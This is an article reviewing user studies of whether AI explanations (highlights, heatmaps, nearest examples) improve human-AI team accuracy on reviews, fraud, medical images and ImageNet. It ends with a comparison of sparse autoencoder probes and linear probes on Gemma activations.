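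| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 82% | 88% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Team with answer and score | 89% | about 90% | about 70% |
| All teams pooled | 89% | 91% | 69% |
| Human alone, on items the AI got wrong | 86% | 81% | 59% |
| All teams, on items the AI got wrong | 73% | 70% | 44% |

Teams with the AI's answer and score beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, a result none of the earlier studies had found. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the teams' accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw highlights for the AI's answer were 88% accurate, compared with 89% for those who saw only the score. Given how much participants' accuracy varied, these highlights are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than one percentage point on those reviews. On book reviews, accuracy was slightly higher with highlights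 than with the score alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither the adaptive versions nor the hand-picked phrases did significantly better.

Two opposing effects nearly cancelled out in the average. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answer made people agree with it more, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by about 5% on the items the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most readers, who then learned to rely on it less.

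The AI's advice as a whole had the same double effect, as the last two rows of the table show. On the beer reviews that the AI misjudged, unaided people were right 86% of the time, but people who saw the AI's answer were right only 73% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann found such losses on all 23 items that the AI got wrong across the three tasks. The teams came out ahead because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. If people had followed the AI only when it was correct and otherwise relied on their own judgment, they would have scored 98% on beer reviews. The actual teams closed about a third of the gap between the AI's 84% and that figure.

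The AI's confidence score was hard to improve on because most of the AI's errors were already among its low-confidence answers. When Bansal and colleagues split each set of reviews at the median confidence, the AI made one error in the upper 25 and seven in the lower 25. Suppose a participant accepted every AI answer in the upper half of the beer reviews and judged the lower half alone, with the average unaided accuracy of 82%. That participant would be 89% accurate overall, the same as the teams that saw the confidence score. To beat this rule, an explanation would have to reveal the one high-confidence error or help people judge the low-confidence reviews for themselves.

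Few people seem to have used explanations in that way. The researchers classified 409 written descriptions of how participants used the AI. Among those who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described checking the AI's reasoning. Another 9% said the highlights helped them read faster, a benefit the experiment did not measure. Participants still liked the better-looking explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

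### How the choice of test items affects the result

The match between people and AI was only approximate. In the main experiment, the AI was four points less accurate than unaided people on books and seven points more accurate on the LSAT. But the selection of items kept their accuracy close enough to leave room for synergy.

The accuracy formula from the first section shows how much this matters. If a team keeps a share *r* of the AI's correct answers and gets a share *d* right where the AI is wrong, it beats the AI only while the AI's accuracy is below

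*d* / (*d* + 1 − *r*)

On beer reviews, the teams had *r* = 0.92 and *d* = 0.73, so the limit is 90%. It is 94% for book reviews and 72% for the LSAT. If the same classifier is right on 95% of the reviews a brewery receives, and people treat its advice as they did in the experiment, the brewery would do better using the classifier alone. In practice, people might come to trust a more accurate AI more, and so keep more of its correct answers but also more of its errors.

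Selection has less effect on the comparison between explanations and the score, because both groups saw the same items, but it still has some. Explanations on beer reviews and the LSAT helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, so their net effect depends on how often the AI was right. With fewer errors in the sample, explanations could have shown a clear gain over the score even if people used them in the same way. That gain would have come from people deferring to the AI, and the AI alone would have done even better. Bansal and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that explanations that fail to help evenly matched partners are even less likely to produce synergy between unequal ones.

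The original analysis compared participants and treated the reviews and questions as fixed, so its statistical tests could not show whether other items would have given the same result. Riedl and Weidmann treated the items as a sample from a larger pool. The teams still beat the better partner on beer reviews (by 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.2) and on book reviews (by 3.6 points, from 1.0 to 6.6). On the LSAT their advantage was 4.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.1 to 9.9. With only 20 questions, seven of which the AI got wrong, that experiment is too small to show that people and AI would beat the AI on other LSAT questions.

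Other features of the design may have limited the benefit of the explanations. People saw the AI's answer before they formed their own view, which can anchor their judgment. They were also crowd workers doing quick tasks, and Bansal and colleagues caution that experts in medicine might respond differently. An average effect near zero can also hide differences between people. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) found that the effect of different kinds of explanation in a geography-guessing task varied with users' openness and experience.

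### Fraud analysts and a working model

Professionals have more reason to study an explanation and more knowledge to judge it with. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three fraud analysts, real payments to an online retailer and the model the retailer already used. The model gives every payment a risk score. The retailer's system approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones, and analysts decide most of the cases in between. The model's predictions are least certain in these cases, so the score gives analysts less guidance than it gave the readers of beer reviews, which should leave more for an explanation to contribute.

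The analysts first worked with only the details of each payment, then also saw the score, and finally the score with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The lists came from LIME and from two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but with new payments and a different design. Four of the original researchers worked on the new study. The results of both studies are below. "Regret" is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

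| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds, first study | Accuracy, redesign | Regret, redesign | Seconds, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
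| With random facts | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first study, the score made analysts faster and less accurate, and explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. The abstract reports that all three methods improved accuracy over the score, but the results section reports that the improvement was not statistically significant. With 200 decisions in one group and 300 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to nine points, and the largest gain was 8.7 points. The analysts also saw the explanations last, after more practice with the task.

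In the redesign, none of the three methods significantly improved accuracy or regret compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment, and TreeInterpreter slowed them by about 14.

### What changed between the two fraud studies

| Feature | First study | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy and related rates | Regret, in dollars |
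| Options for the analyst | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random facts and irrelevant facts |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

Changing the share of fraud in a sample can reverse an accuracy ranking even if the analysts behave identically. At any fraud rate, accuracy can be calculated from the share of frauds that analysts catch and the share of honest payments that they decline. In the first study, analysts with only the payment details caught the most fraud (36%) but wrongly declined more honest payments than analysts with explanations. On a sample that was half fraud, they were the most accurate. At the actual rate of 15%, the same behaviour would have given them about 77% accuracy,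 compared with 78% to 80% for analysts with explanations and 72% for those with the score alone.

The same calculation in the other direction changes the result of the redesign. At the actual fraud rate, accuracy with the score alone was within about two points of accuracy with any of the three explanation methods. If half the payments had been fraudulent, accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 64% or 65% with explanations. Analysts who saw explanations declined fewer payments, which reduces accuracy only a little when fraud is rare but a lot when it is common.

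Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed fraud of $2,000 and a wrongly declined order for $20. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with a measure of lost revenue, using costs that they estimated from data and from talking to the analysts:

regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of honest payments declined) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

A missed fraud costs more than the goods because it leads to surcharges and may attract more fraud. A declined customer may pay another way or come back later, so the expected loss is less than the value of the order. The 4 in the denominator stands for the current sale plus future purchases worth three times as much.

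This choice affected the verdict on the score more than the verdict on explanations. The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points, a significant gain, but barely changed regret. With the score, analysts declined fewer honest payments but caught about the same share of frauds, and missed frauds are the expensive errors. Accuracy is also misleading because someone who approved every payment would be about 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts in any condition. If frauds and honest payments had the same average value, that policy would have a regret of about 13%, which is worse than every condition in the table.

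The option to escalate brought the task closer to the analysts' normal work, where they can pass on a suspicious payment. It also had a large effect on the measured times, because the researchers assumed that a senior analyst would take 600 seconds to decide each escalated payment, always correctly. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments when they had only the details and 2.2% when they also had the score. That difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds per payment that the score appeared to save. The slowdown from explanations, by contrast, was mostly the analysts' own time, presumably spent reading.

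One of the two placebo explanations listed facts about the payment that the researchers had picked at random, and the other listed useless details such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address. Accuracy and regret were similar with placebos and real explanations. However, the analysts saw the placebos last, after they had had time to learn to ignore unhelpful lists.

The larger samples made the comparisons more precise, but precision was still limited because the dollar measure depends mostly on the frauds, and at a fraud rate of 15%, each condition's sample of 500 included only about 75. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the explanation methods. A drop of that size would be costly, but the study was too small to show whether it was real. The study found no evidence of benefit, but its results leave open both a modest benefit and a modest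 harm.

Analysts answered the same questions in every condition, which exposed a mismatch that the first study could not have detected. They were significantly more confident in their decisions when they saw real explanations than when they saw only the score, but they performed no better. They rated the placebos much lower, so they could tell real explanations from meaningless ones. The interviews suggest a reason for the measured effect. Analysts wanted to know how the listed facts related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen rearranged so that the relevant details were easier to find.

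Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of the first study, which they say attributed a significant accuracy gain to explanations. This is wrong for the comparison with the score alone, where the first study found no significant gain either. Neither study showed that explanations improved decisions over the score. Their results differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it in the second.

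Both studies still relied on the same three people and showed them the conditions in a fixed order. Neither reported how well the model would have done deciding these payments alone, so they can't show whether the analysts improve on it.

### Studies from 2025 that report a benefit

The clearest recent benefit of adding highlights to a model's answer and score is speed. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, asked six ophthalmologists to look for early signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They took 15.9 seconds per image when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 11.7 seconds when the system also drew boxes around suspicious regions, a highly significant difference. Accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 78.6%, which could be due to chance.

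The type of explanation probably explains why these results differ from those of the fraud analysts. Early signs of the disease are tiny spots, and the doctor can look inside a box and see whether a spot is there. In a separate check, about 95% of the boxes contained a lesion that specialists had marked. A list of six risk factors for a payment takes time to read, and the analyst can't confirm by looking that any of them means fraud. The boxes also came from the model's own calculation, which scores small patches of the image separately and averages the scores, whereas methods such as LIME approximate a trained model from outside.

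The evidence is limited, though. Three of the six readers were authors of the study. The researchers also selected the images so that two thirds showed disease and the AI was right on 75% of them, compared with about 91% on its full test set. The speed advantage might be smaller in ordinary screening, where most images show no disease and have little to draw boxes around.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used a weaker baseline, the AI's diagnosis without a confidence score. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with an explanation as well. The explanation named a recognised feature of melanomas or harmless moles and marked where it was. Accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of lesion, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but the experiment can't show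 that the explanation was better than a score would have been. The dermatologists also saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanation second. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but they may still have benefited from practice or from a second look.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of SHAP that emphasises what people tend to miss. It uses a record of human decisions and true outcomes to estimate how much the model's prediction could improve on those decisions in the present case, then divides that amount, rather than the prediction itself, among the features. In a crowd-sourced experiment, people who saw this explanation alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw ordinary SHAP alone or the prediction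 without an explanation. The highlights in the study by Bansal and colleagues were chosen without any such information about the reader, and often drew attention to words that the reader would have noticed anyway.

Bansal and colleagues had suggested another remedy, an assistant that collects evidence for each option and leaves the verdict to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested something close to it at Google DeepMind. People and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Alone, the AI was 87.7% accurate and a majority vote of human raters was 80.6% accurate. The researchers first divided the work by the AI's confidence score, accepting its rating when the score was above 0.62 and giving the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the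 combination reached 89.3% overall without anyone having to look at the score or interpret an explanation.

Jain and colleagues then gave the human raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. When the help included the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning, people relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Unlike highlights, search results can give raters facts about the claim that they did not have. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards a verdict began to reduce their accuracy.

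## Image explanations tested against nearest examples and the AI alone

Most heatmap methods were built for image classifiers, but the user studies in the previous section mainly tested highlights on text and lists of facts about payments. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested heatmaps on photographs and compared them with the classifier's confidence score, a simpler kind of explanation and the AI alone. Few user studies make all three comparisons, and this one's appendix gives enough detail to check how each was made.

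### Accepting or rejecting a label

Participants saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. The classifier, ResNet-34, picks the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories 73% of the time. Half of the study used ImageNet photographs, many of which show everyday objects. The other half used Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 dog breeds, which most people find much harder to tell apart.

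Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 lay users through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person judged 30 test photographs in one of five team conditions. Before every question, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three random training images of it, so even the group shown only the score had some help with unfamiliar labels.

One group saw only that. Two other groups also saw a heatmap of the classifier's decision, made with GradCAM for one group and Extremal Perturbation for the other. Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the score for the label as high as possible. A fourth group saw a heatmap from an object detector that marks the main object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. This heatmap served the same purpose as the edge detectors described earlier.

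The fifth group saw nearest examples, which were the three training images with the predicted label whose activations in the classifier's last convolutional layer were most similar to the photograph's. If the label was "lorikeet" but the bird in the photograph lacked the blue and orange pattern of the three lorikeets beside it, the label was probably wrong. Nearest examples are a good baseline for a new heatmap method because anyone with the training images can find them with an ordinary search.

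In the sixth condition, the AI alone, a rule accepted the classifier's label if the confidence score reached a threshold and rejected it otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues tried 19 thresholds and kept the best, 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs. Accepting every label would have been right about 73% of the time on ImageNet and 77% on dogs. The threshold raised this to 80.79% and 81.14%. These figures are higher than the classifier's accuracy because rejecting a wrong label counts as correct, even if the right label is never given.

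### Results on natural photographs

For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose an unusual set of test photographs, with three groups of 50 that had correct labels and three groups of 50 that had wrong ones. "Easy" photographs had a correct label with a score of at least 0.8 or a wrong label with a score below 0.3. "Hard" photographs had a correct label with a score below 0.3 or a wrong label with a score of at least 0.8. "Medium" photographs had scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If the AI alone accepted labels scoring above a threshold between 0.3 and 0.8, it would be right on every easy photograph and wrong on every hard one, so it would be right only about half the time on this balanced set.

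To estimate accuracy on ordinary photographs, they multiplied each team's accuracy in each group by that group's share of the full dataset and added the results. The table shows these estimates. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy in each group.

| Condition | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Team with score | 84.8% | about 76% |
| Team with score and GradCAM | 88.8% | about 80% |
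| Team with score and Extremal Perturbation | about 88% | about 76% |
| Team with score and object detector | about 87% | about 75% |
| Team with score and nearest examples | about 88% | 82.9% |

On ImageNet, the best human-AI team with heatmaps was 8 points more accurate than the AI alone, but people with only the score were already 4 points more accurate, so half of the gain came without a heatmap. The object detector's heatmaps, which contained no information about the classifier, added about 2 points to the accuracy of people with only the score, or about half of the remaining gain.

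GradCAM's 4-point lead over the score also depends on very few decisions. Nearly all of the lead comes from easy photographs with correct labels, which make up about two thirds of the reweighted ImageNet total. People with only the score wrongly rejected 8 of 103 such labels and GradCAM users wrongly rejected 2 of 101, a difference that could be due to chance. Before reweighting, with attacked photographs included, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 72.4% and 72.6%.

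On dogs, only the team with nearest examples did better than the AI alone. That advantage also came from the easy photographs with correct labels. People with nearest examples accepted 97% of those labels, compared with 87% for people with only the score. They rejected fewer of the wrong labels (33% against 42%) and were slightly less accurate on the balanced photographs (56.7% against 58.3%). Nearest examples mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI, as highlighted words had on beer reviews. Wrong labels in this dataset usually name a similar breed, so the three examples look like the dog in the photograph whether or not the label is correct.

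Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet photographs, including some altered by adversarial attacks. The six who saw nearest examples made 138 correct decisions out of 180 (76.7%), and the five who saw GradCAM made 102 out of 150 (68.0%). Nguyen and colleagues call nearest examples "significantly more useful" to experts, but with so few participants the gap could be due to chance. The study also had no group of experts who worked with the AI's score alone.

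### Whether the AI alone was a weak baseline

The published AI-alone figures are based on a different mix of photographs than the team figures. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the AI-alone figures on all available photographs, but the teams saw only photographs from the six groups, which leave out scores from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8. The excluded photographs make up about a fifth of each dataset, and the threshold rule is right on only about two thirds of them.

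The appendix gives the rule's accuracy at every threshold and the size of each group, which is enough to correct the mismatch. On the teams' mix of photographs, the AI alone scores about 84.8% on ImageNet and 85.1% on dogs. People with only the score therefore tied with the AI on ImageNet, and no team, including the one with nearest examples, beat it on dogs. GradCAM still leads the AI by 4 points on ImageNet after the correction, but that lead depends on the same few decisions as its lead over people with only the score.

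Choosing the threshold on the same photographs used to measure accuracy favoured the AI only slightly. The rule has only one adjustable number, the threshold, and moving it from 0.55 to 0.50 or 0.60 changes the rule's ImageNet accuracy by about 0.2 points.

A more serious weakness is that the rule used only the confidence score, while some of the people also saw nearest examples, which a program can compare too. In *AdvisingNets*, Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023) trained a second network to estimate whether a photograph and a training image show the same class. Their method accepts the classifier's label if the photograph matches the nearest example with that label. They tested it on 4,794 photographs from a set covering 200 bird species.

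| Who accepts or rejects the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (every label accepted) | 85.83% |
| Confidence threshold | 87.40% |
| Comparison network | 90.63% |
| Comparison network and people, each taking some photographs | 90.65% |

The comparison network, which uses the neighbours, was 3.2 points more accurate than the threshold. Adding people raised accuracy by another 0.02 points, or one photograph in 4,794. The network is a more demanding baseline than the threshold, but it takes more work because someone has to train it on labelled pairs. A later version of the paper used such a network to choose among the classifier's ten most likely labels. Accuracy at naming the species rose from 85.8% to 88.6%, but processing took about seven times as long.

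The paper also reports that the comparison network beat people shown nearest examples by 25.88 points, which greatly overstates the difference. The people's score of 64.75% comes from an earlier experiment in which half of the labels were wrong, while only about one in seven was wrong in the network's test. If people had behaved the same way on that test's mix of right and wrong labels, they would have scored about 87%, which is 3 to 4 points below the network and about the same as the confidence threshold.

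### Birds with half of the labels wrong

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports that earlier experiment. In each condition, about 60 people judged labels for ImageNet photographs and about 60 others judged bird species. One new explanation added boxes to the nearest examples to show which parts the classifier had matched to the photograph. On birds, people who saw the boxes were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the score. The last column of the table estimates the accuracy that the same behaviour would give at each classifier's real error rate, between 14% and 17%.

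| What people saw with the label and score | Accuracy when label right | Accuracy when label wrong | As tested, half wrong | Ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | about 83% |
| Nearest examples | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | about 87% |
| Nearest examples with matched parts | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | about 81% |

The matched parts made people more suspicious, so the ranking reverses, as it could in the fraud studies when the share of fraud changed. The last column is only a guide, because people might become less suspicious if they saw fewer errors. The matched parts could still be better for someone who mainly wants to catch errors, since people who saw them caught 53% of errors instead of 41%.

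The same reversal appears in the later version of *AdvisingNets*. Its user study compared showing people examples from only the predicted species with showing them examples from the five most likely species. With five species, people caught 49% of wrong labels instead of 22%, and their accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6% on a test set where half the labels were wrong. They also accepted fewer correct labels, 80% instead of 91%. The classifier was actually right 88.6% of the time. If people judged its labels equally well at that rate, showing five species would lower their accuracy from about 83% to 76%, and both figures are below the 88.6% they would get by accepting every label.

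On ImageNet, the 2022 experiment seems to contradict the one from 2021. People with only the score were right 81.6% of the time, and people with nearest examples 75.8%. But each group in 2022 worked with a different classifier and judged different photographs, so the examples may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. In 2021, all groups judged the same photographs and labels.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving people only the photographs with low confidence scores and leaving the rest to the AI, as the fact-checking study in the previous section did with sentences. They chose the score threshold using separate photographs. Averaged over four classifiers, this division of work was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone on ImageNet, but only 0.02 points more accurate on birds. People can correct the classifier's doubtful answers about everyday objects such as toasters,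 but few can tell one flycatcher from another. The most accurate human-AI combination on ImageNet, at 88.6%, used a classifier that gave no explanation.

Giving users more control over the explanation did not help much either. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024) let machine-learning experts choose which parts of a photograph the classifier should compare and see how its answer changed. The 18 participants averaged 73.6% accuracy with this interactive version and 72.7% with fixed explanations.

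### Photographs altered to fool the classifier

The 2021 study included 150 adversarial photographs from each dataset. These have small pixel changes chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label, but the picture looks much the same to a person. On the adversarial ImageNet photographs, people shown nearest examples correctly rejected 75% of the labels, about 4 points more than people shown only the score. The paper reports 0% for the AI alone.

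That score is zero because Nguyen and colleagues kept only attacked photographs that the classifier got wrong. A program that accepts every label must fail on all of them, while a program that rejects every label would score 100%. Accuracy on these photographs therefore measures only how readily someone rejects a label, not whether they can tell correct labels from incorrect ones. A fair test would also include attacked photographs that the classifier still got right.

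The zero is also inconsistent with the rest of the study, where the AI alone rejected labels with low scores. The researchers divided the attacked photographs by score in the same way as the natural ones, with 50 in each group. The study's usual threshold would therefore have rejected the third with scores below 0.3 and some of the medium third, so the AI alone should have scored between a third and two thirds. People with nearest examples would still have done better on ImageNet, but by much less than 75 points.

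On dog images altered by an adversarial attack, people who saw only the AI's score did best, and explanations tended to make people accept the wrong breed. The heatmaps usually marked a large part of the dog without singling out a feature that distinguishes breeds.

### Automatic heatmap scores and human results

Researchers often rank heatmap methods with automatic scores because these need no participants. Nguyen and colleagues checked three scores that compare a heatmap with a human-drawn box around the object. A heatmap passes the pointing game if its strongest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the heatmap's marked region and the box, divided by the total area they cover. Under the third score, a heatmap is correct if a box drawn around its marked region has an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

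None of the scores predicted well which photographs people would judge correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, between IoU and accuracy with GradCAM on ImageNet, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

The design would have made even a real relationship hard to detect. About two people judged each photograph with a given heatmap, so the accuracy for a single photograph was very noisy. The analysis also used only photographs with correct labels, and on ImageNet people accepted nearly 90% of those, which left little variation to predict. People can also often recognise the object without any heatmap. The result is good evidence against using these three scores to choose a heatmap for this task, but it is not evidence for or against deletion, insertion or other scores that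 test a heatmap against the model.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that avoided most of these difficulties. It replaced photographs with wavy lines that meant nothing to the participants. Each line contained either a peak or a valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size, and a simulated AI sorted the lines by which one they contained. A heatmap showed where to look, but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley.

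The 200 participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Baer and colleagues slid the marked region sideways to vary how much of it covered the true feature, and otherwise kept the heatmaps' appearance the same.

| Overlap between heatmap and true feature | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
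|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly affected accuracy, but the effect was uneven. Accuracy fell 6.6 points when overlap dropped from 100% to 85%, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the experiment can't show whether an error of that size does harm. Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% overlap. At 70% it was already close to guessing, so a further loss of correctness made no meaningful difference.

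Even with perfect heatmaps (100% overlap), only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, their predictions were barely better than guesses, but 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100% overlap.

These results suggest that correctness can matter to users despite the weak correlations from 2021. People who can recognise a dog can judge its label without the heatmap, whereas the people looking at wavy lines had to rely on it. The results also show that a pass mark can mislead. A region shifted by 30% of its width has an IoU of 0.54 with the true one, which would count as correct under the 0.5 rule used for photographs, but participants with such heatmaps did little better than chance in this task.

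Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps, so their experiment doesn't show whether a poor heatmap is merely useless or draws attention away from the right place. They also measured whether people could predict the output of an AI that was always right. Someone deciding whether to accept a label has to notice when the AI is wrong, and a heatmap that correctly shows what the AI used may not help with that.

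## Sparse autoencoders compared with ordinary classifiers

A language model's activations often contain information useful to its developers, such as whether a user's request is harmful. The standard tool for extracting it is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Because a linear probe needs only labelled examples and very little computation, it is the strong baseline for detecting concepts with sparse autoencoder features.

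### How a classifier uses learned features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 datasets. They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at the last token, which is a list of 3,584 numbers. The ordinary probes learned from these numbers. For the other probes, the researchers passed the activation through a sparse autoencoder, which replaces it with the strengths of 16,000, 131,000 or about a million features, nearly all of them zero. For each feature they calculated

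difference = |average strength in positive examples − average strength in negative examples|

and then trained a classifier on only the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference.

Autoencoders lose some information, so Kantamneni and colleagues expected ordinary probes to do better when good data were plentiful, but hoped autoencoder features would help when data were poor. A probe with 3,584 weights can fit 30 training texts in countless ways, most of which rely partly on coincidences in those texts. If the autoencoder has already separated the activation into meaningful concepts, a classifier needs only the few that matter, so it has fewer weights with which to memorise coincidences or wrong labels. The same reasoning applies when one of the two classes has very few examples.

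The first results were encouraging. In a post from a two-week research sprint, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that the autoencoder probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples.

### What the features add to a full toolkit

In each of the paper's 113 datasets, the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy to state, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or a tweet is happy. Others are hard even for people to answer, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Kantamneni and colleagues scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing at random scores 0.5.

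Their main test, the "quiver of arrows", measures how much a new method would help someone who already has good ones. The starting quiver contained five methods that work on raw activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added the autoencoder probes to the quiver, repeated the process, and took the change in test AUC as the new probes' contribution.

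Choosing the best method by its validation score rather than its test score matters because a larger set of methods has more chances of a lucky test score. Suppose the five baselines and six autoencoder probes (three sizes of autoencoder, each with 16 or 128 features) were all equally good, and their test scores differed only by chance. An autoencoder probe would then have the highest test score on 6 of every 11 datasets, on average. Kantamneni and Engels describe making a version of this mistake in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They appeared to be getting better results with autoencoder probes on some very noisy datasets until they stopped choosing the best method by its test score.

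With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes to the set of methods slightly lowered the average test AUC. A larger set can do worse because a weaker method sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance and is chosen over a better one.

The researchers then tested the probes on worse data, cutting the training set to as few as two examples in one test and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in another. Adding the autoencoder probes did not improve the average result at any setting in either test, although the researchers chose them on validation data for up to 40 datasets. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels then contained errors too and could not be used to choose between probes, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with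 logistic regression and found that it had no advantage.

The last condition used eight datasets to test each method on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. The autoencoder probe often did worse than logistic regression, and one case shows why. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was only 0.64, because the feature, though labelled "mentions of living rooms", did not respond to the French phrase at all.

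Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight autoencoder designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend could be due to chance. Over the same period, designers had substantially improved reconstruction, the measure they usually optimise. An autoencoder can reconstruct its data well from the wrong features, as the experiments with artificial data described earlier showed.

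### One win rate and three baselines

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Those probes used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength across the whole text rather than its strength at the last token. This should help when the evidence is spread out, as when a dangerous request appears in the middle of a long message.

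Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on a random selection of their datasets. Probes on last-token features had beaten the baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and with max-pooling the win rate rose to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token, so the comparison didn't separate the effect of using learned features instead of raw activations from the effect of using the whole text instead of its final token.

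Bricken and colleagues had given their baseline the whole text too, by taking the highest value of each raw activation number. That is a weak way to do it. A feature is supposed to stand for one concept, so its peak strength means something, but a single number in a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. If *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, the probe's score is

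score = Σₜ *w*ₜ (*x*ₜ · *v*), where *w*ₜ = exp(*x*ₜ · *q*) / Σₛ exp(*x*ₛ · *q*)

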